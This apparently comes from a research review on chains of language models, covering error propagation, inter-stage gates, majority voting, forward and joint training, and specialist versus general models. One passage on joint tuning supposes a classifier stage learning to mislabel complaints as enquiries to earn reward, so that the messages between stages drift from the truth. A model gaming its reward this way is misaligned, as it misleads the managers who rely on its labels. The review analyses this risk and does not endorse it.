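In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that errors became less common along a chain of models. They asked prompted models about ten subjects, such as DNA and the Roman Empire. One model wrote an answer, and one or two others revised it in turn, each given the original question and all the earlier answers. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of it was hallucinated, meaning fluent but unsupported by the facts.

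In the chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy, which they measured separately, also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. They then followed individual claims from one answer to the next:

| What happened to the claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The next model corrected it | 35.2% |
| It stayed wrong | 21.3% |
| It became less wrong | 19.4% |
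| The next model deleted it | 11.4% |
| It became more wrong | 7.3% |
| It was right and the next model spoiled it | 3.8% |
| It changed in some other way | 1.6% |

Some of the improvement therefore came from deleting claims rather than correcting them. This reduces hallucination but can also make an answer less useful.

Each model's average exactly matches the average for its position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always wrote first and LLaMA-3-70B always wrote third. This seriously weakens the main result, because LLaMA may hallucinate less even without an earlier answer to revise.

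In a smaller comparison, Jamshidi and colleagues tried the three models in all six orders. When GPT-5.3 came last, its answers scored 0.326 and 0.338 for hallucination, compared with about 0.42 when it came first in the main test. Its factual accuracy stayed at about 0.79. So the same model does seem to hallucinate less when it revises earlier answers, and the small loss of accuracy in the main result may have come from LLaMA. Jamshidi and colleagues don't report how many times they ran each order, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

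These models also had an easier task than the stages in a chain of specialist models, because each one revised the whole answer and could correct any part of it. A stage that only extracts an account number can't correct a wrong label.

### Do late errors do more harm?

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, report that late mistakes do more damage than early ones, even though more of the work depends on the early steps. They took correct step-by-step solutions that Qwen2.5-7B had written for school mathematics problems, inserted an error at one step, and asked the model to continue from there. The model was prompted, and all the steps were part of one piece of reasoning.

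On four-step problems, the model's original accuracy was 95.8%. A wrong number at the second step lowered accuracy by 14.6 points, at the third by 29.6, and at the fourth by 51.7. On three-step problems, replacing an operation with its opposite lowered accuracy by 17.9 points at the second step and 56.8 at the third.

Later mistakes may do more damage because fewer steps remain to repair them. A mistake in the second step has two later steps that could repair it, while a mistake in the last step has none. The loss roughly halves with each additional step after the error, which is what would happen if every later step repaired about half of the mistakes that reached it. Zhang and colleagues instead say that the model becomes committed to its line of reasoning and stops questioning it. The repair explanation is simpler because it doesn't require the model to become any worse at noticing mistakes.

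The numbers are also in doubt, because an appendix to the same paper gives losses of 59.9, 60.5 and 61.7 points for wrong numbers at the second, third and fourth steps. By those figures, the loss is nearly the same whichever step the error occurs at. The two sets of results can't both describe the same experiment, so they are weak evidence for checking late steps more carefully than early ones.

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) finds that early faults do more harm than later ones, but it concerns faults in the computation rather than mistakes in reasoning. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, faults during the first output token lowered average accuracy from 76.3% to 73.4%, while faults during later tokens lowered it only to 76.2%. In a multiple-choice test the first token may well be the answer, so the harm probably depends on what that token contains.

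### Why the results differ

The results of the text experiments are mostly compatible, because the experiments gave later steps different information. In both *Hallucination Cascade* and the late-error experiment, every step had access to the original question, so a later step could check an earlier output against it and start again if necessary. This gave early mistakes more chances to be corrected.

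In the strict chains of *The Decomposition Tax*, once a stage had dropped a relationship between two numbers, later stages could only guess at it, and adding more stages wouldn't have helped. On MATH-500, losing information early hurt performance more than losing it late for six of the seven models that Bu and colleagues tested, which is the opposite of the late-error result. The early and late versions of their chain also differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

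A model can fail to correct an earlier error even when it has access to the original input. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* cites research in which models that went wrong in a conversation didn't recover, although they still had the earlier messages. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) inserted false information into the stored memory of two 7-billion-parameter models. The error always remained in memory one round later, and its influence faded only gradually after that.

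An earlier output can also mislead a stage that would have done better without it. Bu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which software tests written by language models found 25% of faults when written independently of the code, but 14% when written after it. A flawed program can lead a model to write tests that accept the flaw. Similarly, a drafting stage that receives both the letter and a form with errors may rely on the form instead of the letter.

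### What might change with fine-tuned stages

*The Decomposition Tax* and *Hallucination Cascade* used general models with different instructions or positions in the chain, none of them fine-tuned for its stage. A chain of fine-tuned models should still lose information, because a stage can't use input it never received, however it was trained. The size of the loss and what it takes to fix it could be quite different.

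Bu and colleagues' repairs took little work: they added a phrase to one stage's instructions, or pasted the problem into another stage's input. But a fine-tuned extraction stage that has learned from 200 forms without relationships may ignore a new instruction to include them, so the company might have to correct the forms and retrain it. A drafting stage trained only on forms may also make poor use of the original letter. Its training examples should include both the letter and the form, and in some of them the form should contain an error that the letter reveals. Otherwise the stage could learn that the form is always reliable.

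Fine-tuned stages may also be worse at correcting mistakes in their inputs. A general model can detect a wrong total and recalculate it, but a specialist trained only on correct inputs hasn't been trained to check them. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, the pizza-order models refused some genuine orders because the phrasing differed from the training data. Results from prompted chains probably understate this kind of failure, since their stages haven't been trained on a narrow set of inputs.

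But fine-tuning makes forward training possible. A stage could learn from its predecessor's typical mistakes and correct those it can detect from the original letter. Nobody seems to have run Bu and colleagues' comparison on a chain of fine-tuned language models. The telephone company could do so by training two drafting stages on the same letters, one with forms filled in by clerks and one with forms filled in by its extraction stage, and testing each with and without the letter. It would need a separate test for the gates and votes that could catch the remaining errors.

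## How can errors between stages be caught or reduced?

A check between stages works best when it can compare an output with something reliable, such as the original letter or a billing record. Running a stage several times and keeping the most common answer removes occasional mistakes, but not those the model makes every time. Training the stages to work together can make the chain more accurate, but it may make the messages between them harder to interpret and the stages harder to replace.

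### Checks between stages

A gate is a check between stages that can pass an output, reject it or return it for another attempt. The gate that takes the fewest resources is a schema check, in which an ordinary program tests whether every field is present and has a permitted value. The program can also check fields against records. If the extraction form lists a £40 refund request for March, the program can look up whether the customer paid £40 twice that month, but it can't determine whether the customer was complaining about that payment.

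A verifier model can judge things that a program can't. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, altered 346 figures extracted from company filings and tested whether five prompted verifiers could catch the errors without seeing the filings. The weakest, Llama 3 70B, caught 51.4% of the errors, and the strongest, Qwen3.5 397B, caught 87.0%. Altered percentages were generally easier to catch than altered dollar amounts, because a large company's costs can be wrong by 15% and still look plausible. A verifier that could read the filings could check the figures against them instead of relying on plausibility alone.

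Singh and Pawar don't report how often the verifiers flagged correct figures, a rate that greatly affects human review. Suppose the extraction stage gets 50 of 1,000 letters wrong, and a verifier catches 87% of those but also flags 10% of the correct ones. It will send about 139 letters to a clerk, and fewer than a third of them will contain an error. At two minutes each, checking them will take under five hours, compared with 33 hours for all 1,000. About six or seven errors will still get through, or more if the clerk stops paying attention because most flagged letters are correct.

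### Early gates and late ones

Singh and Pawar also studied where to put a gate. Their chain has four prompted models, which extract figures, calculate changes and ratios, write a report, and review it. Each receives only the previous model's output. In one example, the first model extracts Boeing's cost of goods as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second calculates an 8.3% increase from that figure, the third writes about cost pressures, and the fourth approves the report.

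Singh and Pawar describe the movement of errors between stages as a Markov process, in which an error's next state depends only on its current one. The four states are a raw fact, a derived figure, part of a narrative, and invisible. At each boundary, a gate either catches the error or lets it escape into the next state. The escape probabilities were 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%, so they recommend prioritizing the earliest gate.

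The rise is less steep than it looks because each reported rate is a share of all 346 errors, including those that earlier gates had already helped to remove. The last column below instead gives the rate as a share of the errors still present, assuming that these include all the ones the gate caught.

| Position of the gate | Caught, out of all errors | Errors still present | Caught, out of those present |
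|---|---|---|---|
| After extraction | 75.4% | 96.8% | 78% |
| After calculation | 51.7% | 70.2% | 74% |
| After writing | 10.7% | 24.6% | 43% |

By this measure, the escape rates are about 22%, 26% and 57%. Errors still become harder to catch once they are part of a narrative, but the second gate does nearly as well as the first.

The Markov model multiplies the probabilities of an error getting past each of the three gates, and predicts that 10.6% of errors will survive. But 23.1% got past all three, because the gates tended to miss the same errors. Only 16.2% survived to the final report, since some errors dropped out of the text without being caught.

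Without gates, 60.7% of the errors remained, so the gates clearly helped. A single check at the end left 58.4%, but that comparison is unfair because the final check could only detect errors, while the gates passed corrections to the next model. Singh and Pawar also didn't test the first gate alone. It caught three quarters of the errors, yet 70.2% still appeared in the next output, and the largest drop came after the second gate. An early gate is probably worth adding, but this experiment doesn't show that it would be enough.

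The gates also had the advantage of comparing figures with reference values, which few companies could do. But reports that went through the gates scored lower on internal consistency, averaging 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for reports checked only at the end. In about a third of the cases that the gates caught, the next model dropped the wrong figure but failed to use the right one. A chain that passes forms between stages can avoid this by having a program, rather than a model, overwrite the wrong field.

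### How a vote lowers the error rate

A company with no reference values can run a stage several times and take the most common answer. Suppose each run is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. A majority of three is wrong only if two or three runs are wrong, which has a probability of

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

If p is 5%, this is about 0.7%. For any odd number of runs n, the probability that most are wrong is

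Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where k runs from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs fail. The result is even better if the wrong runs give different answers, because they don't combine against the right one.

Shared errors limit the gain. If the extraction stage always reads "the payment before last" as the last payment, five runs will agree on the wrong amount. A simple way to model this is to assume that in a share ρ of cases all the runs succeed or fail together, while in the rest they are independent. The error rate is then

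ρp + (1 − ρ) × (the independent rate).

However many runs there are, it can't fall below ρp.

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) give both formulas in *The Six Sigma Agent*. They work at Lyzr, which sells AI agents. Their system divides business tasks into small steps, runs each step on several prompted models, and groups similar answers before counting votes. If the vote is close, it adds more runs. They report 3.4 errors per million steps, the rate set by the Six Sigma manufacturing standard, and a 14,700-fold improvement over a single small model.

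Patel and colleagues calculated these error rates using the formula for independent errors and an assumed error rate of 5% per run, as shown in an appendix to the paper. But they also report a correlation of about 0.08 between the errors of different model families. The table compares their published figures with the results of the two formulas.

| Runs | Published error rate | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.08 |
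|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11% | 0.12% | 0.51% |
| 9 | 0.008% | 0.0033% | 0.40% |
| 13 | 0.00034% | 0.0001% | 0.40% |

With that correlation, 13 runs would leave about 4,000 errors per million steps, a 12-fold improvement instead of a 14,700-fold one. Going from five runs to 13 would hardly help. Patel and colleagues say that 11 runs would meet the Six Sigma standard even with a correlation of about 0.99, but by their own formula 11 runs miss it even with no correlation.

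In the reported measurements, votes were close enough to need more runs on about 11% of steps, ranging from 8% for financial documents to 14% for contracts. If each run had a 5% chance of error and the errors were independent, two or more of five runs would be wrong on only 2.3% of steps. The models must therefore have made more errors than assumed, or the steps often had more than one reasonable answer.

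A close vote can still flag a case for human review. In one example, the models split three to two on the severity of a security problem, so the system sent it to a person. But if 11% of votes are close at each of three stages, up to a third of letters would need a clerk's review.

### A million steps without an error

The most impressive result for voting is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). Their system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using three pegs and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

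MAKER made a separate request to a small prompted model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each vote on each move. The model received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position. Voting continued until one answer led by three votes.

The effect of requiring a lead of k votes is easy to calculate if there is only one wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by k, and swap every vote. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer ahead by k, and it's less likely by a factor of (p/(1 − p))ᵏ, where p is now the chance that a single vote is right. The right answer therefore wins with probability

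1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If one vote in 1,000 is wrong, trying each move once would produce about 1,049 mistakes. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a billion per move, so the chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, but the system still needed more than three million requests.

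MAKER also discarded any answer that was too long or badly formatted. Meyerson and colleagues found that discarding badly formatted answers, instead of repairing them, reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. A model that breaks the format may already have made a mistake in working out the move.

One move took 18 votes. In the published examples of wrong answers, the model read a stack from the wrong end and put disk 13 where the rules didn't allow it. The format check passed these answers because every disk was still listed once. A program that checked moves against the rules would have rejected them without a vote.

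### Why the puzzle suits voting

Each move in MAKER's strategy has one right answer, so a program can count identical votes. Each request needs only the current position and previous move, so no necessary information is lost between requests. Because the researchers knew the right answers beforehand, they could measure the error rate on a sample of moves before paying for the full run. They also supplied the strategy, so the model didn't have to work out how to divide the task.

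The telephone company's classifier has some of these advantages, because a program can count votes for five labels, but its drafting stage has almost none. Five good replies to the same letter will all be worded differently, and grouping them by meaning needs another model, which can make its own mistakes. If the form omits a death in the family, all five drafts written from it will too.

Voting can fail even on a puzzle whose steps can be checked. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried a similar method on Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of coloured pieces must swap places along a row. With 12 pieces on each side, the solution takes only 168 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini, given the strategy in its prompt, never solved the puzzle with one vote per move, and solved it 16% of the time when an answer needed a lead of three votes.

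The model was reliable on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. It often miscounted identical pieces in a long row. Extra votes make the result worse when most of them go to the same wrong answer. If that answer has a 60% chance on each vote, the right answer wins only 23% of the time when the winner must lead by three votes, and 12% when it must lead by five.

Pushkin and Abbé partly solved this by asking the model to predict eight moves at a time, from both the current and previous positions, whenever the ordinary votes disagreed. A move that was difficult from one starting point was sometimes easier from another. The success rate rose from 16% to 56%, but the number of tokens per solution also rose, from about 1.3 million to 5.6 million.

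They also found that different models struggled with different moves, so voting across models may help. Repeated runs of one fine-tuned specialist all share the gaps in its training data. A company might do better to train several versions on different examples and have them vote, although it would then have more models to test and maintain.

### Training on the previous stage's real outputs

Forward training trains each stage on the previous stage's actual outputs, which can reduce the mismatch between a stage's training inputs and the inputs it receives in use. Voting can't fix this mismatch.

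In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) chained two small translation models, the first translating French into English and the second translating that English into German. They trained both models on talks, then used them to translate photo captions. Keeping the first model fixed and training the second on the first one's English captions raised the German score from 16.30 to 22.37 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

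Some of the gain must have come simply from training on captions. To separate the two effects, the researchers would also have had to train the second model on human-written captions. Still, the result shows how much a later stage can improve without changing the earlier one.

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TeamTR*, analysed what happens if a developer doesn't collect new training data each time an earlier stage changes. They studied teams of fine-tuned models that take turns adding to a shared conversation. Suppose a developer collects conversations once and then updates n models in order. If each update shifts the conversations by up to d, the second model trains on data that is out of date by d, the third by 2d, and so on. The total mismatch is

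d + 2d + … + (n − 1)d = dn(n − 1)/2,

which grows with the square of the number of models. Collecting new conversations after every update removes this mismatch. For three models, it halves the penalty in the paper's guarantee, so the benefit is modest in a short chain. Their full method, which also limits the size of each update, beat single models and other ways of updating one model at a time by 7.1% on average.

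### Passing on more than one answer

A stage usually passes on only its most likely answer, which can lead to the wrong final choice. Suppose the classifier gives a letter a 40% chance of being a complaint about a bill, 35% about a refund, and 25% about a late payment. If refund and late-payment complaints both go to the payments team, that team has a 60% chance of being the right choice, but a chain that passes on only the top label will send the letter to billing.

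In general, if x is the letter, z a possible intermediate answer and y the final output, the later stage should use

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | z),

which weights the output for each candidate by the chance that the candidate is right. This assumes that z contains everything the later stage needs.

The interface therefore needs fields for several candidates and their probabilities, and the later stage needs training examples that contain them. The probabilities also have to be reliable. If labels with a stated confidence of 90% are right only 60% of the time, the drafting stage will rely on them too heavily. A company can check this by grouping test letters by stated confidence and counting how many labels in each group are right.

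Passing several candidates to the next stage may not help much. When Lee and colleagues gave their second model several English versions of each caption, the German score rose only from 16.30 to 16.95. However, they hadn't trained the second model to use several versions, and the first model, which produced the candidates, had never trained on captions.

### Tuning a chain on its final result

Joint optimisation adjusts stages according to how well the whole chain does. If the stages communicate in text, the developer can't simply trace the final error back through the words, but can treat the final result as a reward. In the translation chain, the first model's reward was

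log p(German reference | English message),

where p is the probability that the second model gives to the right German translation. The first model then learned to write whatever English helped the second one most, while the second learned to translate the messages it received.

A developer can also tune prompts and weights together. For instance, they can search for better instructions while the weights are fixed, then fine-tune on the runs that ended in correct answers, and repeat. This needs a reliable measure of success for the whole chain, which is harder to find for customers' letters than for mathematics.

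*PARM* (Fan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) trains the models that choose between the stages' outputs and leaves the stage models unchanged. The chain turns a written optimisation problem, such as planning a delivery schedule, into a mathematical formulation and then into a program that solves it. The stages use two 7-billion-parameter models, one specialised in mathematics and the other in code, neither fine-tuned for this chain. Each model produces 32 candidates, and a selector at each stage picks one. In the selector's training data, a formulation counts as good if at least one program written from it gives a verified answer.

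The table shows the share of problems the chain solved with its main pair of models before and after this training, using the same type of selector both times.

| Collection (number of problems) | One candidate, no selector | Untrained selectors | Trained selectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt (100) | 39% | 44% | 50% |
| IndustryOR (100) | 9% | 11% | 13% |
| NLP4LP (65) | 9% | 11% | 12% |
| ComplexOR (19) | 11% | 16% | 11% |

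"Untrained" here means the selectors had learned to score answers in general but not for this chain. Training them on the final result helped on three collections, but the gain was larger than one or two problems only on NL4Opt. Much of the improvement came from having any selector at all. On school mathematics problems, trained selectors raised accuracy from 92.7% to 96.3%, but Fan and colleagues didn't report a comparison with untrained ones. The chain also has to generate 64 candidates instead of two.

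The training signal can also label poor plans as good. For the school problems, each plan was used to write ten programs, and one right answer was enough for the plan to count as good. A poor plan that leads to a right answer only 5% of the time would still have about a 40% chance of counting as good.

Training the stages themselves can have a larger effect. *JADE* (2026) describes a system that searches documents and answers questions. Before joint training, adding a stage to select documents lowered the system's average score from 41.74 to 41.13. After joint training, the same stage raised the score from 57.10 to 58.24. A stage that doesn't help at first can therefore become useful once the stages are trained together.

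### When stages adapt to each other

Joint tuning rewards a message for its effect on the final output, whether or not the message is true. Suppose the drafting stage writes warmer replies to enquiries than to complaints. The classifier could get a higher reward by labelling polite complaints as enquiries. Customers might get better replies, but a manager who counted the labels would underestimate the number of complaints, and a new drafting stage that relied on the labels being accurate would do worse.

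Lee and colleagues measured this effect directly. They compared the English messages with captions written by people, as well as scoring the final German.

| Training on captions | English message (BLEU) | Final German (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second model only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both models, rewarded for the German | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with an added reward for fluent English | 21.63 to 25.05 | 26.88 to 27.67 |
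| Both, with added rewards for fluency and matching the photograph | 23.65 to 26.24 | 27.82 to 28.08 |

Joint tuning improved the German, but the English drifted far from the human captions. Training only the second model achieved about three quarters of that gain and left the English messages unchanged. Training only the second model is probably the better place to start for a company that wants to read what passes between its stages.

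The added rewards improved both scores, so a chain doesn't always have to give up readable messages for a better result. Rewarding fluency alone isn't enough, because a message can be good English and still have nothing to do with the photograph. The telephone company has no photographs, but it could reward the classifier for agreeing with labels that clerks have checked. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) reports success with another training method on the same kind of translation chain.

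These were small translation models from before the current generation, and nobody replaced either one with a new model after joint tuning. Xie and colleagues propose a way to replace a model in a team of fine-tuned language models. They first train the new model to behave much like the old one in the team's conversations, then resume updating the team. Their guarantee covers the later updates but not the replacement itself, which can still make the team worse.

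The problem is harder when stages exchange internal vectors instead of text. In the systems that *LatBridge* (2026) studies, replacing a model means adapting the interface next to it. With a text interface, the new model can at least read its input already.

Stages might also depend on each other's usual behaviour without any joint training. *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) studied a prompted chain that rewrites a customer's request, plans a response, chooses a tool and writes a reply. Choosing the tool caused the most trouble, but adding five corrected examples to that stage's prompt made the chain worse on two of three models. Adding corrections to the rewriting stage worked better than adding them to the tool stage on all three models, although the difference was statistically significant on only two.

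When Yoon and Kim replaced the tool-choosing stage's output with the right choice, the chain improved greatly on both models they tested, so the last stage could evidently use better input. This casts doubt on their suggestion that the last stage had adapted to the tool-choosing stage's usual errors and was disrupted when those errors were corrected. The added examples may instead have led the tool-choosing stage to make worse choices. In practice, developers should retest the whole chain after repairing any part of it.

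*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of systems built from several language models, describes the coupling between modules as unstudied. The translation results make this claim slightly too strong, but nobody seems to have measured both what the messages mean and how much quality drops when each stage is replaced in the same jointly tuned chain of language models. The telephone company could do both. It could keep a copy of every stage from before the joint tuning, then swap the copies back in one at a time to see how far the quality of replies falls. It could also ask clerks to check the tuned stages' labels and forms against the original letters.

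## Does a chain of narrow models do better than one capable model?

Small fine-tuned models can match or beat much larger general ones on narrow, repetitive tasks, and they usually cost less to run. But many published comparisons use an old or poorly prompted general model, and few test a chain. When researchers train a single model on the same examples as the narrow models, the scores usually differ by a few points, and the narrow models don't always score higher.

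### Three fair rivals

The telephone company could answer its letters in three ways without building a chain of narrow models. It could write a good prompt for a strong general model. It could fine-tune an end-to-end model on letters and finished replies. Or it could train one model on all three subtasks, using the same labels, forms and replies as the chain.

Comparing the chain with the prompted general model shows whether the company needs to train anything. Comparing it with the end-to-end model tests whether the labels and forms help, and comparing it with the model trained on all the subtasks tests whether separate weights help.

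Beating a weak general model doesn't show that a chain of narrow models is better than a capable one. A general model can score badly because it's two years old, or because its prompt didn't specify the output format. Helland and colleagues, for example, compared their three-stage system only with simpler arrangements of the same GPT-3 model. A fair test would use a current general model with a carefully written prompt, and would take its test cases from a different source than the training data. A model trained on thousands of examples from one collection learns that collection's conventions, such as how its annotators choose between two similar labels, while the general model has to guess them.

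### What a small model saves

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* estimates that serving a 7-billion-parameter model involves 10 to 30 times less delay, energy and computation than serving one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. Belcak and colleagues took this figure from other publications rather than measuring it. *Exstill*, which describes a chip for running language models, still relied on the same estimate in November 2026.

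A chain loses some of the saving from using small models because it makes several calls. If each of three small calls costs a twentieth of one large call, the chain costs 15% as much as the large call. Parameter counts can also exaggerate the saving, because many large models now use only some of their weights for each token. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 402 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion per token. It needs only about twice as much computation per token as an 8-billion-parameter model, although all its weights have to fit in memory.

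Belcak and colleagues acknowledge two other costs. A server that runs one specialist is harder to keep busy than one that runs a general model for everybody, and a company that runs its own models has to pay people to look after them. They accept that the outcome depends on the case. If V is the number of letters a year, g and s are the costs per letter of the general model and the chain, and F is the extra yearly cost of upkeep, the chain is cheaper only if

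V × (g − s) > F.

Suppose the general model costs 2p a letter and the chain costs 0.3p, but maintaining the chain takes 200 hours of staff time a year at £40 an hour. The company would need about 470,000 letters a year to break even. With 20,000 letters a year, it would save £340 in running costs and spend £8,000 on maintenance.

### Small models that choose tools

Much of the evidence for small specialists comes from tool use, in which a model calls other programs to look something up or carry out an action. In *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling*, Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model that Meta released in 2022. They used ToolBench, a large collection of requests that involve real programming interfaces. The model passed 77.55% of 1,100 test requests, compared with 26% for ChatGPT and 2.73% for Claude.

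Those rivals date from around 2023, and the researchers only prompted them. The small model was trained on 187,542 examples from the same collection as the test, so the result doesn't show that a small dataset would be enough. ChatGPT also judged the answers without running the tools. Jhandi and colleagues warn that the model's performance on other tools is uncertain because its training data is so closely linked to the test.

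The score is harder to interpret because of another model in the comparison, ToolLLaMA. It has 7 billion parameters and its developers had also fine-tuned it on ToolBench, yet it passed 30.18% of the requests at best. A model a twentieth of its size did more than twice as well, which specialisation alone can't explain. The smaller model's answers may have suited the automatic judge better.

Zhou, Magesh and colleagues ran a more careful test in *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (October 2026). Their system divides a request into steps, finds up to 15 possible tools for each step, and picks one. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 21,361 ToolBench requests and compared them with Llama 4 Maverick, prompted in four ways. A request counted as a success only if the model chose exactly the right set of tools.

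| Test | Maverick, best prompting method | Fine-tuned 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, same part as the training data | 30.6% | 41.5% |
| ToolBench, mostly different tools | 20.8% | 25.8% |
| Gorilla (other tools, one per request) | 16.0% | 29.9% |
| CRAFT (other tools, one per request) | 47.9% | 69.0% |
| TaskBench (other tools, several per request) | 80.6% | 72.8% |

Even the smallest Qwen model reached 37.6% on the first test. The lead on Gorilla and CRAFT shows that the training taught more than the patterns of one collection. But Maverick came out in April 2025, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test a newer general model. Maverick also seems to have been a poor match for this procedure. Using the same steps as the Qwen models, it scored 10.1%, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 20.5% before any training.

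Maverick had also written the examples for the first round of training and helped decide which tools counted as correct. The students did better than their teacher partly because a second round, using reinforcement learning, rewarded them for finding the right tools. That round raised the largest model's score from 36.2% to 41.5%.

The result is a success for one model trained on all the subtasks. It doesn't support using separate specialists, because the same weights divide the request and pick the tools, with a different prompt for each job.

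### A specialised procedure with a general model

*Beyond Generalist LLMs* (Borman, Wandabwa and colleagues, 2026) compares "specialist" and "generalist" systems, but all of them used the same general model, with no fine-tuning. The task was to turn a diagram of a business process, such as handling an online order, into a working agent. In the specialist system, a program split the diagram into steps and gave the model only the information it needed for each one. The generalist systems, the coding assistants Cline and Roo, planned the work themselves.

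Agents built by the specialist system called exactly the right tools in 57.7% of runs, compared with 48.6% for Cline's agents and 38.1% for Roo's. The specialist system used about 55,000 tokens to build an agent, while Cline and Roo each used more than a million. It led Cline by only three points on a broader measure of whether the agent followed the process. Borman and colleagues designed the ten test processes themselves, and each had a fixed correct path, which suits a fixed procedure.

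So if a company uses an ordinary program to divide the task, it may get much of the benefit of splitting without training a model for each part.

### A fine-tuned chain against an end-to-end model

*Models Can Model, But Can't Bind* (Gao, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct comparison of a fine-tuned chain with an end-to-end model. Each problem describes a planning decision in words, such as how many batches of each product to make with limited machine time. In the chain, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model copies the numbers into a form, and a second stage turns the form into code for a program that finds the best plan. The end-to-end model, fine-tuned from the same base, writes the code directly from the description. The table also shows two general models that the researchers prompted without fine-tuning.

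| Type of problem | Chain | End-to-end model | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource allocation (248 problems) | 58.1% | 51.2% | 89.9% | 87.9% |
| Transport (50) | 96% | 88% | 98% | 100% |
| Job scheduling (50) | 100% | 96% | 100% | 90% |

The chain beat the end-to-end model on all three problem types, but only the resource-allocation difference is too large to attribute to chance. The chain solved 23 resource-allocation problems that the end-to-end model got wrong, while the end-to-end model solved six that the chain got wrong. The specialist had only 387 training examples.

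The comparison wasn't quite even. The specialist went through its training data six times and the end-to-end model three times. For transport and scheduling, the chain's second stage was an ordinary program, while the end-to-end model had to write all the code. Indenting the form for transport problems, which made it about three times as long, was enough to reverse the result for those problems, with the chain scoring 80% and the end-to-end model 90%.

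The general models' large lead on resource allocation comes from the bigger problems. The specialist had trained on problems with up to 11 quantities to decide. The chain solved 99.2% of test problems within that limit but only 11.2% of larger ones. Training the specialist on problems with up to 15 quantities raised the chain's overall score to 75.4%, still well below the general models' scores. A narrow model can therefore do very well within the range of its training data and fail on most cases outside it, so a company needs to know that its cases will stay within that range.

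Gao and colleagues didn't train one model to fill in the form and then write the code, so their results can't show whether the chain needed separate weights.

### Separate weights or shared ones?

An older experiment did make that comparison, in a chain that uses tools. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Small LLMs Are Weak Tool Learners*, divided the work among a planner that decides what to do next, a caller that uses the tools and a summariser that writes the final answer. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on ToolBench in four ways. The table shows results for tools that appeared in the training data.

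| Training | Right decision about the next step | Right action | Invented tool names |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, on the whole task | 81.9% | 53.3% | 2.3% |
| One model, on all three subtasks | 85.1% | 51.8% | 3.0% |
| Three models, each on its own subtask | 87.5% | 45.1% | 7.7% |
| Three models, first on the whole task and then on their own subtasks | 88.9% | 58.9% | 0.6% |

Training the three models separately improved planning but made the actions worse. The caller apparently learned less about using tools when it wasn't also trained to explain plans or write answers. Fully separate training gives up this benefit of training on related tasks together, which researchers call transfer. The best results came from training one model on the whole task, making three copies and then specialising each copy. Some of that gain may have come from the second round of training itself. The base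 model was from 2023, and a newer one that can already use tools may benefit less from transfer.

Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, made a much larger comparison at Dialpad, which sells business telephone software. They fine-tuned 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on eight customer-support tasks, such as classifying a request and summarising a call. Models trained on a single task scored higher than those trained on several tasks together, by an average of 1.2 points on the four public tasks and about 0.9 points on the company's own four. For four of the 13 models, however, the version trained on several tasks scored higher on the company's tasks. Each task was done separately rather than as a step in a chain, so the study measures only how well the models do individual tasks.

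Fine-tuning on a small dataset can lower a model's scores, as it did on one of the public tasks, which involved answering questions from a product's help pages. There were only 200 training examples, and fine-tuning all the weights on them lowered the scores of six of the seven models in the main comparison, in one case from 49.0 to 39.6. The score measures word overlap with a reference answer. The training questions were simulated, while experts wrote the test set, so some of the fall may reflect a difference in style.

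Tasks seem to share weights better when they are similar. In *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025), one shared adapter did about 1.5% better than separate ones on a set of related reasoning tasks. On a mixed set of eight tasks, it did 0.3% better with one base model and 6.8% worse with another. *Disentangling Task Conflicts in Multi-Task LoRA via Orthogonal Gradient Projection* (2026) describes a way to reduce conflicts between tasks during training. With this method, a shared adapter performed about as well as separate adapters but added only as many weights as a single one.

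Cleaning the input can change which design performs better. Huynh, Guerin and Callwood (2026), in *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring*, trained 8-billion-parameter models to mark interviews on nine criteria, such as empathy, using about 1,000 candidates' responses. They measured agreement with human markers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. With raw transcripts, one model for all nine criteria scored 0.247, and nine separate models averaged 0.170. After another model removed filler from the transcripts, the single model scored 0.257 and the separate models averaged 0.316.

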